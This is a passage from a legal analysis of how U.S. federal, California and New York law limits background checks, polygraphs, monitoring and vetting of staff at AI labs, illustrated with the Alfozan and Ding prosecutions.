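The lab can then skip the advance disclosure, the authorisation and the copy of the report. If it takes an adverse action because of the report, it must afterwards give the employee a summary of the report's "nature and substance", but it does not have to name the people the investigator interviewed.

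The reference to written policies could make this exception broad. For example, if a lab's policy requires staff to declare payments from foreign institutions, the lab could hire a firm to check whether an employee had complied, even without suspecting that employee of anything. The exception fits applicants poorly, because the lab's policies do not yet bind them and the provision's heading refers to "employee investigations". A court might also reject a policy written so broadly that it turned every routine check on staff into a compliance investigation.

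### The national-security exception

The exception in 15 U.S.C. 1681b(b)(4) covers only "an agency or department of the United States Government". The head of the agency, or a senior official with delegated authority, must make a written finding that:

- the report is relevant to the agency's own national-security investigation;
- the investigation is within its jurisdiction;
- there is reason to believe that following the rules on adverse actions would cause one of the listed harms, such as endangering someone, prompting a suspect to flee, exposing classified information or seriously delaying the investigation.

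"National security investigation" here means only an official inquiry into whether someone may have access to classified information, or whether such information has been lost or compromised. The model weights of a lab with no classified work would not ordinarily count as classified information.

Even for an agency, the exception removes only the duty to provide a copy of the report and a description of rights before an adverse action. The agency must still tell the person that it may obtain a report, and must get their written authorisation. When the investigation ends, or secrecy is no longer necessary, the agency must give the person a copy of the report with any classified information removed, notice of any adverse action based on it, and a reasonably specific description of the investigation.

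A private lab cannot make the required finding. A federal partner could not make it for the lab either, because the exception applies only to an adverse action by the federal agency itself. The U.S. Code also lets a government agency, but not an employer, forbid a reporting agency to reveal certain requests for records if the government agency certifies a danger such as harm to national security.

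### Scores and monitoring tools

Some vendors now sell employers a score for each applicant or employee instead of a written report. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in Circular 2024-06 that background dossiers and algorithmic scores from outside companies can be consumer reports. The circular covered tools for monitoring current workers as well as for hiring. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

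The withdrawal did not change the Act's definitions, and workers can still sue under them. Employers can no longer expect the bureau to follow the circular's reading, but a court could reach the same result. For example, a vendor might combine court records, social-media posts and travel data into an "insider risk" score and sell it to labs. That vendor would be evaluating information about people and supplying the result for employment decisions, which closely fits the definition.

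The case is weaker if the lab runs the software itself on its own access logs, because the vendor may never assemble or see information about the workers. Many products fall between these two examples. A monitoring score may also qualify for the misconduct exception if the vendor produces it for a genuine investigation, but that is harder to argue for a tool that scores every employee every day.

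### What California adds

California enacted the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) in 1975 because legislators considered the federal Act too weak. Under section 1786.2 of the California Civil Code, a report is investigative if it contains information on character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life "obtained through any means". The report need not involve interviews, so almost every report on foreign ties that a lab buys would qualify. The definition of an agency also omits the word "regularly", which appears in the federal definition, so it is easier to apply to a consultant who seldom does such work.

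Section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires written authorisation and a separate disclosure, as federal law does, but the California disclosure must also state the purpose of the report, the nature and scope of the investigation, the agency's name and contact details, where to find its privacy practices, and a summary of the person's right to inspect its files. The lab must provide a box the person can tick to request a copy of the report. If they tick it, the lab must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report, whether or not it plans to reject them.

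These duties apply whenever an employer seeks a report, so a disclosure from years earlier may not be enough when a lab buys new reports on current staff. In *First Student Cases* (2018), the Supreme Court of California let a school-bus driver pursue ICRAA claims after a company that had taken over her employer ordered background checks on its drivers.

ICRAA also limits the reporting of old information, including a general seven-year limit on adverse items. The text on Counsel Stack makes an exception where a regulator explicitly requires the employer to check older records, but none for well-paid jobs. An outside firm therefore could not report that an engineer had hidden a foreign payment nine years earlier, unless a court held that the looser federal rule overrides California's.

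ICRAA also covers some public records that an employer's own staff collect. Under section 1786.53 of the California Civil Code, a lab that collects records of an arrest, indictment, conviction, civil court case, tax lien or unpaid judgment must send the person a copy within seven days. The person can waive this right by ticking a box, but the lab must still provide a copy if it takes an adverse action because of the record. If the lab suspects the person of misconduct, it may withhold the record until its investigation ends.

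The list omits research papers, patents, social-media posts and company registers, which are the main public sources on a scientist's foreign ties. Under the California Code (2010), ICRAA is not intended to change existing law on background investigations that employers conduct without an agency.

Under California's ICRAA, an employer that seeks a report because it suspects the subject of "wrongdoing or misconduct" need not give the disclosure, obtain the authorisation or send the copy required by section 1786.16. Seyfarth cautions that some duties relating to adverse actions still apply. Unlike the federal exception, California's does not mention compliance with company policies. A lab that hired a firm to check whether all its staff had declared their foreign income might therefore satisfy federal law and still violate ICRAA.

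California's exception is not expressly limited to employees, so a lab might use it for an applicant it suspects of forging a degree. But a lab could not use it merely because an applicant has a brother in Tehran, since that is not misconduct.

Section 1786.50 of the California Civil Code lets a person recover actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. Courts can add punitive damages for grossly negligent or wilful violations.

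The California Court of Appeal held in *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc* (2026) that a person can claim the $10,000 without proving any harm beyond the violation. Tina Parsonage accepted a job as a Walmart sales associate in 2018. The company's 14-page disclosure listed six agencies that might prepare her report, instead of naming the one that would. She got the job, and a trial judge dismissed her claim because she had lost nothing. The appeals court reversed the dismissal in February 2026, and the Supreme Court of California declined to review the case in April, according to its *Results from the petition conference 4/29/26* (2026).

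Parsonage's lawyer had filed similar claims against Walmart for 141 named plaintiffs, which at $10,000 each would total $1.41 million. Such claims are harder to bring in federal court, where the Constitution requires a concrete injury.

### Does ICRAA prevent counterintelligence checks?

Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies and universities defend against economic espionage. In April 2026 he argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that ICRAA "in effect" prevents companies from assessing employees for foreign influence. He said the law requires disclosure, consent and a copy of the report, while a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to override the state law.

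Lyons correctly described the duties for reports that a company buys from an outside firm, but those duties mostly do not apply to research by a lab's own staff. A lab with capable investigators can examine an applicant's publications, employers and business interests without ICRAA's consent form, and it only has to share the kinds of court and tax records that the statute lists.

His concern about sharing assessments has some merit. A detailed report might show a real agent which parts of a cover story had failed, and the agent's handlers could then prepare the next applicant better. People who know the applicant may also refuse to talk if they expect the applicant to read their comments.

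Under the 2009 edition of the California Civil Code, an agency that shows a person its files does not have to reveal sources it used only to prepare the report, unless they are public records or commercial databases. The agency could still have to name those sources in a lawsuit. The lab also has to provide a copy of the report, so the agency would need to write it without identifying the people it interviewed.

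ICRAA largely rules out secret investigations by an outside firm of someone whom the lab does not suspect of wrongdoing. It does not forbid a firm to investigate foreign ties or a lab to act on the findings.

Overriding ICRAA would not by itself make such an investigation lawful, because the FCRA would still require the lab to disclose that it may obtain a report, get permission, and hand over a copy before rejecting the applicant. Lyons did not discuss the FCRA, but he separately asked for federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. Congress would have to make that authority override the FCRA as well.

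His objection is strongest when a lab hires someone despite minor concerns and plans to watch them more closely. Federal law would not require the lab to provide a copy of the report, because it has not taken an adverse action. Under ICRAA, a new employee who ticked the box would receive the full report and learn what the lab was worried about.

Just Security cites Lyons's testimony but claims only that state employment law "can complicate security vetting". It suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information and send labs only a recommendation on access. This might work under both statutes, because their definitions of a reporting agency generally require fees or dues. A federal office that advised labs free of charge would probably not qualify, so neither statute would entitle the applicant to a copy. That would solve Lyons's problem, but an applicant whom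 the government had confused with someone else might have no way to find out.

### The case for showing people their reports

Parsonage's report wrongly stated that she had been convicted of driving a commercial vehicle on a suspended licence, when the offence involved an ordinary one. Walmart hired her anyway, but an employer looking for a driver might not have. The Court of Appeal pointed out that people who never see an inaccurate report may never learn why they lost a job. It also cited the legislature's concern that errors hurt employers by "denying them access to honest and productive persons".

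Mistaken identity is a particular danger in security checks. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a credit bureau's product that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the product flagged him as a possible match, though he was not on the list. The class action covered 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

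A foreign-ties report can contain the same mistake. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in the Latin alphabet, and Arabic and Persian names can have several English spellings. A firm could easily attribute another scientist's military research or directorship to an applicant. The applicant is often best placed to notice the mistake and can sometimes correct it with a single document.

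Access to the report can also expose bias. A firm might mark down everyone with a degree from a Chinese university, then give the lab only a rating of "high risk". If the report explains the rating, the applicant can challenge the reasoning and a lawyer can check whether it complies with Title VII, which would be much harder with the rating alone. The explanation also helps the lab, which would be responsible for a discriminatory decision even if an outside firm suggested it.

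### A foreign-ties report on one applicant

Suppose the San Francisco lab offers its engineering job to the naturalised citizen born in China, subject to a report on foreign ties. It orders the same report on everyone who receives an offer for this kind of work, whatever their origin. The outside firm will search public sources and interview former colleagues.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Law |
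|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The lab gives the candidate a federal disclosure and a separate California one, which names the firm. The candidate authorises the report and ticks the box for a copy. | FCRA and ICRAA |
| Tuesday 2 March | The lab makes the required certifications and orders the report. It also sends the notice about interviews, which is due by 5 March. | FCRA and ICRAA |
| Wednesday 3 March | The lab's own staff find a civil lawsuit in court records. They must send the candidate a copy by 10 March. | ICRAA |
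| Monday 15 March | The firm delivers its report, which lists the candidate as a director of a drone company in Shenzhen. The lab must send a copy by 18 March. | ICRAA |
| Tuesday 16 March | The lab is inclined to withdraw the offer. It sends the report with a description of the candidate's rights, and invites a reply by 23 March. | FCRA and ICRAA |
| Thursday 18 March | The candidate shows that the director has the same name but a different date of birth, and disputes the report. The firm normally has until 17 April to reinvestigate. | FCRA |
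| Friday 2 April | The firm corrects the report, and the lab confirms the offer. | |

The lab uses separate federal and California disclosure forms because the Ninth Circuit held in *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019) that adding state disclosures to the federal form violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). If the California form had listed several firms that might prepare the report, as Walmart's did, the candidate could claim $10,000 even though they got the job.

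If the candidate had been the director and concealed it, the lab could withdraw the offer, provided it would do the same over a concealed directorship in Toronto. The lab would then have to send the final notice, and the candidate would have 60 days to request a free copy of the report from the firm.

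## What a private employer may ask, test and monitor

The rules on background reports apply when a lab pays an outside firm to look into someone. Other laws limit the subjects a lab may ask about, even when its own staff ask the questions. A lab that copied the government's clearance questions would break several of these laws.

### The thirteen clearance guidelines

Federal officials decide who may hold a clearance by following a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, who serves as the Security Executive Agent. The Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, in force since June 2017, cover thirteen subjects, lettered A to M, and describe what may disqualify a person and what may count in the person's favour on each. Under Guideline F, for instance, unpaid debts are a concern, but less so if the person lost a job or got divorced and then dealt with the debts responsibly.

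Officials weigh all the evidence together, including how long ago something happened, how old the person was and whether it is likely to happen again, but one serious problem can be enough for a refusal. Someone who refuses without good reason to cooperate with the investigation will normally fail.

The government does not disqualify an American solely for holding a second citizenship. A lab that rejected all dual citizens would be stricter than the government and would risk the kind of claim that Clifford Chance settled.

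| Subject (guidelines) | What a government investigator may ask about | Main limits on a lab in California | Where New York differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance and foreign ties (A, B, C) | Support for violence against the government, relatives abroad, foreign property and passports | No singling out people by origin; no asking applicants whether they are married | A state statute expressly protects citizenship and immigration status |
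| Sexual behaviour (D) | Conduct that is criminal, reckless or open to blackmail | Discrimination law and a constitutional right to privacy | The state constitution gives no comparable right against private employers |
| Honesty and past conduct (E) | Lies, rule-breaking and broken commitments to employers | Few, if the question itself was lawful | Similar |
| Finances (F) | Debts, unpaid taxes, gambling and unexplained wealth | Credit reports only for certain jobs; no salary history | Similar, with a different list of jobs |
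| Alcohol and drugs (G, H) | Problem drinking and any drug misuse, including cannabis | No questions about past addiction or past cannabis use | Employers generally may not test for cannabis |
| Mental health (I) | Diagnoses, treatment and hospital stays | No questions before an offer, and limits afterwards | Similar |
| Crime (J) | Criminal conduct, even without a charge | Mostly convictions, and only after a conditional offer | State law allows earlier questions; New York City does not |
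| Handling secrets, outside work and computer misuse (K, L, M) | Leaks, security breaches, second jobs and unauthorised access | Few, if the lab treats everyone alike | Similar |

The last row is the most useful to a lab. Guideline K covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets, so taking files from a former employer counts against someone seeking a clearance. A lab may ask every candidate about such conduct, and about second jobs or unpaid posts at other research institutes. These questions address theft more directly than questions about illness, debt or relatives.

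If a lab asks about relatives, it has to avoid using the answers as a proxy for national origin. California also bans asking applicants about marital status, so "Does anyone in your close family or household live abroad?" is safer than a question about a spouse.

### Criminal records

Guideline J covers any credible evidence of criminal conduct, even if the person was never charged. California restricts private employers much more. Its Fair Chance Act generally forbids employers with at least five workers from considering criminal history before making a conditional offer.

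The state's employment regulations (California Civil Rights Council, *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025) apply this ban to internet searches. Security staff who research an applicant's foreign ties before an offer therefore may not also look for convictions, but they may look for civil lawsuits, including a former employer's claim that the applicant stole trade secrets.

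The ban on early checks does not apply where the law requires the employer to run a criminal check. A lab's own security policy does not create such a requirement. A job that needs a security clearance may not qualify for the exception either, because the law must require the employer to run the check, and the government runs clearance investigations itself.

Some records remain off limits after the offer, including arrests that did not lead to a conviction, juvenile cases, and convictions that a court has sealed or dismissed. Pending charges are an exception, so a lab could consider that an applicant was awaiting trial for stealing another company's code.

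Before the lab withdraws an offer because of a conviction, it must assess whether the conviction has a "direct and adverse relationship with the specific duties of the job". Suppose the Canadian candidate has a four-year-old conviction for copying a former employer's customer database. The new job would let the candidate copy model weights, so the conviction is closely related to the job. A drink-driving conviction from the same year would have little to do with the work.

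The lab must then tell the candidate in writing which conviction it is relying on and enclose any record it used. The candidate has at least five business days to reply, and five more if they dispute the record and are gathering evidence. The lab must consider what they send. The California Civil Rights Department's *Know Your Rights* explains that if the lab makes a final decision to refuse the candidate, it must also tell them of their right to complain to the department.

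If a lab asks about convictions earlier than the law allows, it cannot later penalize an applicant for not mentioning one. In a clearance investigation, however, deliberately omitting a conviction can disqualify the applicant.

The regulations also cover current employees whom an employer reviews because of a policy change. If a lab introduces vetting in 2026 for engineers it hired in 2022, it must follow the same steps before removing any of them because of a conviction.

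San Francisco's stricter *Fair Chance Ordinance* forbids employers from considering convictions more than seven years old, unless the job involves supervising minors or dependent adults. A lab there could not consider a nine-year-old conviction for stealing trade secrets, even if it was relevant to the job.

The law is less clear in the rest of California. The California Civil Rights Department's fact sheet *The Fair Chance Act* lists convictions more than seven years old among the information an employer can never consider. But the regulations contain only a presumption against blanket policies that count such convictions, and an employer can try to rebut it.

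San Francisco tightened its procedure in August 2026. According to Simmons, Kaldor and colleagues, in *Effective August 10, 2026, the Amended San Francisco Fair Chance Ordinance*, an employer that receives a timely reply must delay its decision for a reasonable period and reconsider it. The employer must abandon the decision if the person makes a reasonable factual showing that it rests solely on a conviction not directly related to the job. The ordinance protects current employees as well as applicants.

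New York State lets an employer refuse to hire someone whose conviction relates directly to the job, or whose employment would create an unreasonable risk to property or other people. The employer must first weigh a list of factors, including the person's age at the time of the offense and evidence of rehabilitation.

### Money and credit

Debt can make a person easier to bribe, and unexplained wealth may mean that someone has already paid them. California lets employers use credit reports only for certain categories of job, including those with access to trade secrets or other valuable confidential information that the employer takes reasonable steps to protect. This should cover an engineer who can copy unreleased model weights, but not a receptionist at the same lab. The lab must tell the person in writing which category it is relying on.

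New York State's restriction took effect in April 2026, with an exception for non-clerical jobs that involve regular access to trade secrets. New York City already had a similar rule.

A credit report shows loans and missed payments but not bank balances, so it seldom reveals unexplained wealth. A lab can ask about outside income, but Seyfarth notes that California forbids employers from asking applicants about their salary history. A request for five years of earnings would therefore be unlawful there if it covered pay from previous jobs. The lab can instead ask whether any other organisation still pays the applicant or has a claim on their work.

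Federal bankruptcy law bars private employers from firing someone solely for having gone bankrupt, but several appeals courts have held that it does not stop them from refusing to hire someone for that reason.

### Drugs and alcohol

Federal agencies may not grant a clearance to anyone who currently uses controlled substances unlawfully. Recreational cannabis remains illegal under federal law, so the ban applies even to an engineer who uses cannabis bought from a licensed shop in San Francisco. Past use is also a concern, though time and a signed promise to abstain can reduce that concern.

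Employers in California generally may not penalise people for using cannabis away from work or ask applicants about past use. Slides from the California Civil Rights Department list an exception for positions that involve a federal background investigation or security clearance. The San Francisco lab has no classified work, so the exception does not cover its engineering job. The lab may still forbid employees to possess cannabis or be impaired at work.

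The lab has more freedom with other illegal drugs. It may ask about current use and require a test after making an offer. Under the California Civil Rights Council's regulations, it may also test an employee whom it reasonably believes to be under the influence at work. Questions about past addiction or rehabilitation count as questions about disability. Asking how much someone drinks is also risky, because the answer may reveal alcoholism.

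### Medical and psychological questions

The federal Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and California law apply different limits at each stage of employment:

- **Before an offer**, a lab may not require a medical or psychological examination, or ask questions likely to reveal a disability. It may ask whether the applicant can do the job.
- **After an offer but before work starts**, it may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering similar jobs and keeps the answers in separate, confidential files.
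- **During employment**, medical questions must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The lab must normally finish its other checks before it asks medical questions. In *Leonel v. American Airlines* (2005), the Ninth Circuit ruled against an airline that had taken applicants' blood before completing their background checks. Testing in that order makes it hard for a rejected applicant to tell whether illness was the reason. A California lab should therefore make a conditional offer, then complete the criminal and background checks, and then ask any medical questions.

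Guideline I lets officials consider hospital stays, diagnoses and failure to follow treatment, though they may not hold counselling alone against anyone. A lab that obtained the same information after making an offer would have trouble using it. In California, the lab may withdraw the offer only if the person cannot perform the essential duties or would endanger health or safety. A general belief that people with depression are easier for foreign agents to recruit would not meet that standard.

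Personality tests can also count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the Seventh Circuit held that the ADA restricted an employer's use of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use partly to diagnose mental illness. The company said it used the test to measure personality traits when choosing managers, but the test could exclude people with mental disorders. A lab that wants to test how applicants react to pressure should use exercises drawn from the job.

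The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 generally forbids employers with 15 or more workers to request family medical history or ask about genetic tests, even after a job offer. An internet search likely to uncover such information also counts as a request. An investigator who looks up an applicant's relatives because of their foreign business interests should not research the relatives' illnesses. None of the thirteen clearance guidelines covers relatives' health.

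### Politics, private life and social media

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, and Title VII does not cover political opinion. California's Labor Code, however, prohibits employers from controlling their employees' political activities or using threats of dismissal to make them adopt or abandon a political position. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the Supreme Court of California interpreted this protection to cover support for causes as well as candidates. A lab could not threaten to dismiss an engineer for campaigning for a law to pause AI development, but it could dismiss one who leaked model weights to help the campaign.

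California law also mentions lawful conduct away from work, but the state's courts have generally refused to read this as a separate right to do anything legal in one's spare time. New York more directly protects certain off-duty political and recreational activities, except those that create a material conflict of interest involving the employer's trade secrets. That exception could apply to an engineer who advised a rival lab at weekends.

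California generally bars employers from requesting passwords to personal social-media accounts, asking people to open those accounts in the employer's presence, or requiring people to hand over private posts. An employer may request posts that it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of employee misconduct or lawbreaking. New York has similar limits on access to personal accounts.

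Labs may read public posts, subject to discrimination law. A government directive also covers "publicly available social media information", according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance*. A clearance investigator therefore has less of an advantage over a private lab in reading public posts than in obtaining criminal or medical records.

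### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an applicant or employee take a lie-detector test, or to use the results of one. Applicants and employees cannot waive these rights by contract, so a lab could not avoid the ban by adding a clause to an engineer's employment agreement.

Government employers are exempt. Other exemptions cover defence and intelligence work. For example, federal officials may test employees of Pentagon contractors as part of a counterintelligence operation, as well as employees of contractors to the CIA or the National Security Agency. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, these exemptions "do not allow private employers/contractors to administer such tests".

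A Pentagon contract could therefore allow the government to polygraph a lab's staff, but it would not allow the lab to run its own tests. The exemption for Pentagon contractors refers to their employees generally, not only to those who work on the contract. But the test must serve a federal counterintelligence purpose, so officials could not screen a lab's commercial recruits just as a favour to the lab.

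The exemption that an AI lab is most likely to use concerns investigations of theft and similar losses. It permits a polygraph but no other kind of lie detector, and only on these conditions:

1. The lab is investigating a specific loss, such as theft of trade secrets or industrial espionage.
2. The employee had access to what was taken.
3. The lab has a reasonable suspicion, supported by facts, that this employee was involved.
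4. At least 48 hours before the test, excluding weekends and holidays, the lab gives the employee a signed statement that describes the loss, the employee's access and the basis for suspicion.

If logs showed that an engineer's account had sent model weights to an unknown server at 3 a.m., and a colleague had seen the engineer at work then, the lab might meet these conditions. It could not test all forty people with access to find out who was responsible, because access alone is ordinarily not enough for suspicion. It also could not test staff annually as a deterrent or because it feared a future theft.

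The employee may refuse the polygraph test or stop it at any time, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*. The employer needs other evidence before it can dismiss someone because of the result or a refusal.

The federal act does not displace stricter state laws. California's *Labor Code section 432.2*, as published by Public.Law, forbids employers to "demand or require" a polygraph test as a condition of employment. They may request one only after giving the person written notice of the right to refuse. A California lab that satisfied the federal exemption could therefore ask the suspected engineer to take a polygraph but could not require it.

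Steven McDoniel worked for a licensed cannabis grower in California when thieves took cash and cannabis from its storage room. The company told employees to take polygraph tests and dismissed McDoniel after he failed. Seyfarth's *Prohibited Polygraph Provides Pecuniary Possibility for Plaintiff-Employee* (2025) reports that a jury awarded him $100,000 for non-economic harm. In *McDoniel v. Kavry Management* (2025), the California Court of Appeal upheld the award and held for the first time that a violation of the state polygraph law could support a claim for wrongful dismissal.

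Federal law also exempts security firms that test people applying to guard proprietary information, among other things. An AI lab is not a security firm, but its guard contractor might qualify. In California, that contractor still could not require applicants to take the test.

These laws can also cover new technology. The federal definition of a lie detector includes voice-stress analysers and any "similar device" used to give an opinion about someone's honesty, so it may well include software that rates an applicant's truthfulness from facial movements in a video interview. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts let an applicant sue the pharmacy chain CVS over interview software under the state's lie-detector law. The federal act does not cover written honesty questionnaires.

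### Monitoring devices and travel

A lab has wide scope to monitor its own computers and networks. Federal wiretap law generally allows an employer to intercept communications if the employee has consented, and a signed policy on company devices is usually evidence of consent. California requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential conversation, so an engineer's consent does not cover a friend on the other end of a call. New York requires employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to notify new staff in writing and obtain their acknowledgement.

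California's constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers too. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office that two employees shared, because someone had been viewing pornography there at night. The Supreme Court of California found that the camera intruded on the employees' privacy. It still ruled for the employer, which had a good reason, activated the camera only outside working hours and never recorded the two employees. A lab could use that decision to defend a targeted investigation of downloads from a server that holds model weights, but the decision would help much less if the lab secretly collected all its engineers' personal messages.

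The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees of larger businesses in full since 2023. A lab must tell staff and applicants what personal information it collects about them and why. Staff and applicants can ask to see, correct or delete that information, with exceptions for purposes such as legal claims and security. The law treats citizenship, immigration status, precise location and the contents of private messages as sensitive. The law has no general exemption for insider-threat files, so a lab should decide in advance which records it could lawfully withhold from an engineer under investigation.

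Clearance holders must report certain foreign travel and contacts to the government under a separate directive. A lab may adopt a similar rule for everyone who can reach model weights. It should ask for dates, destinations and any company equipment taken, but usually not the purpose of the trip. Asking the purpose could force the Saudi candidate to disclose a pilgrimage to Mecca, or a colleague to disclose medical treatment abroad. A lab can also reduce the danger by lending clean laptops to all staff who travel to high-risk countries, whatever their reasons for going.

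It can also require employees to report attempts by outsiders to obtain confidential information. Both duties should apply to staff of every origin.

### Automated risk scores

The insider-risk scores that some vendors sell may fall under California's rules on automated decisions as well as the FCRA. The state rules took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules cover software that makes or "facilitates" a decision about an employment benefit, including promotion and other favourable terms of work, so having a manager make the final decision does not exempt the system.

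The rules exclude firewalls and antivirus programs that do not make decisions about employment benefits, so a tool that blocks a suspicious download should be exempt. The rules probably do cover a tool that ranks engineers by risk so that managers can take the highest-scoring ones off a project.

The regulations also forbid discrimination through a "proxy", which they define as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A score that rises with messages in Farsi or flights to China could meet that definition, even if the software never receives anyone's nationality. Judges may consider whether the lab tested the system for bias, how recently, and how it responded to the results. The lab must keep the relevant data for four years. It cannot avoid responsibility by buying the score, because a vendor that screens people on its behalf can count as its agent.

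From 1 January 2027, separate privacy rules require businesses to give notice before they let software replace or substantially replace human judgement in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. They will also have to explain the system on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules also require businesses to assess the privacy risks of using automated monitoring to infer an employee's reliability or behaviour. New York City requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools, but not of tools that only monitor current staff.

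### Labour rights and whistleblowing

Under Guideline K, giving protected information to an unauthorised person, including a journalist, is a security concern. A lab that applied this standard to every disclosure would break labour and whistleblower law.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private employees below supervisor level when they act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union. A lab may not spy on their organising or punish them for it. For instance, it may investigate an engineer who posts source code in a staff chat group, but it may not search the group for people who complain about the vetting programme.

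California protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

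The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act added a more specific protection in January 2026. It covers employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

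Security software cannot reliably distinguish a protected report from a theft, since both may begin with an engineer copying a confidential file. The lab may investigate the copying. If it finds that the engineer sent a safety evaluation to the Attorney General and nothing to anyone else, it should get legal advice before it withdraws the engineer's access, because the withdrawal could be unlawful retaliation. The laws that protect such reports would not excuse the engineer for also sending the model's weights to a competitor.

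## Proposals for vetting at AI labs

Lawyers, a former CIA officer, the White House and several senators have proposed ways to control access to sensitive research. Some would screen people by their contacts and conduct, others by nationality. Two recent criminal cases against engineers at AI companies allow a rough test of the nationality rules.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras showed him on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to use. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations,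 which carries up to five years in prison. His trial begins on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, 2026).

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, but his lawyers say in filings that he has been a lawful permanent resident since 2020. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) adds that he had a naturalisation interview scheduled for November. He was therefore a U.S. person under export rules, so a policy of admitting only U.S. persons would not have kept him out.

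A citizens-only policy would have, though perhaps for less than a year and a half. OpenAI would probably also have broken the law by applying it. Almost anyone who received a green card in 2020 was still within the deadline for seeking citizenship in July 2025, so section 1324b protected them.

A different kind of check might have found the ties that prosecutors have described. They say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) cites a CNBC report that he was also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm. A question about outside business interests when he applied could have revealed that role if he already had it and answered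 truthfully, but OpenAI would have had to ask again if he took it on later.

None of this establishes that he was spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI, many of which may include trade secrets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. In October magistrate judge Alex Tse kept him in custody after questioning a Saudi consulate's offer to pay his entire bond, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

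### Linwei Ding and Google

The evidence against Linwei Ding is much stronger, because a jury has heard it. According to the trial summary in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still employed at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company in China.

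In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August the trial judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge acquitted him of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft conviction, though some accounts still describe him as convicted of both crimes. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

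Ding formed the business ties described at trial after Google hired him, so even a thorough check of his application would have missed them. Google had a better chance of catching him by watching for bulk uploads to personal accounts, or by requiring staff to declare outside jobs and acting on false declarations.

Lyons, the former CIA officer who testified to the Senate in April, mentions a third person, the American chemist Charles Lieber. Lieber took a $50,000 monthly salary from a Chinese university while running a laboratory at Harvard. A jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying about his Chinese ties, not of theft. His case is still a useful comparison because a nationality rule would not have applied to him.

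| Rule | Alfozan in July 2025 | Ding | Lieber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted |
| U.S. persons only | Admitted | Excluded, unless he had a green card or asylum | Admitted |
| No Chinese citizens | Admitted | Excluded | Admitted |
| Everyone declares outside work and income | Depends on when his Saudi ties began | Would have had to disclose his Chinese companies or lie | Would have had to disclose his salary or lie |

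Two cases at AI companies, one of which has not gone to trial, provide almost no evidence about which employees are most likely to steal. If half of the industry's researchers were non-citizens and stole at the same rate as citizens, two thieves picked at random would both be non-citizens a quarter of the time. Investigators may also look harder at foreign employees, and nobody can count the thefts that companies never noticed. The cases do show that particular filters can fail, since a single failure is enough to establish that.

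### Technology control plans

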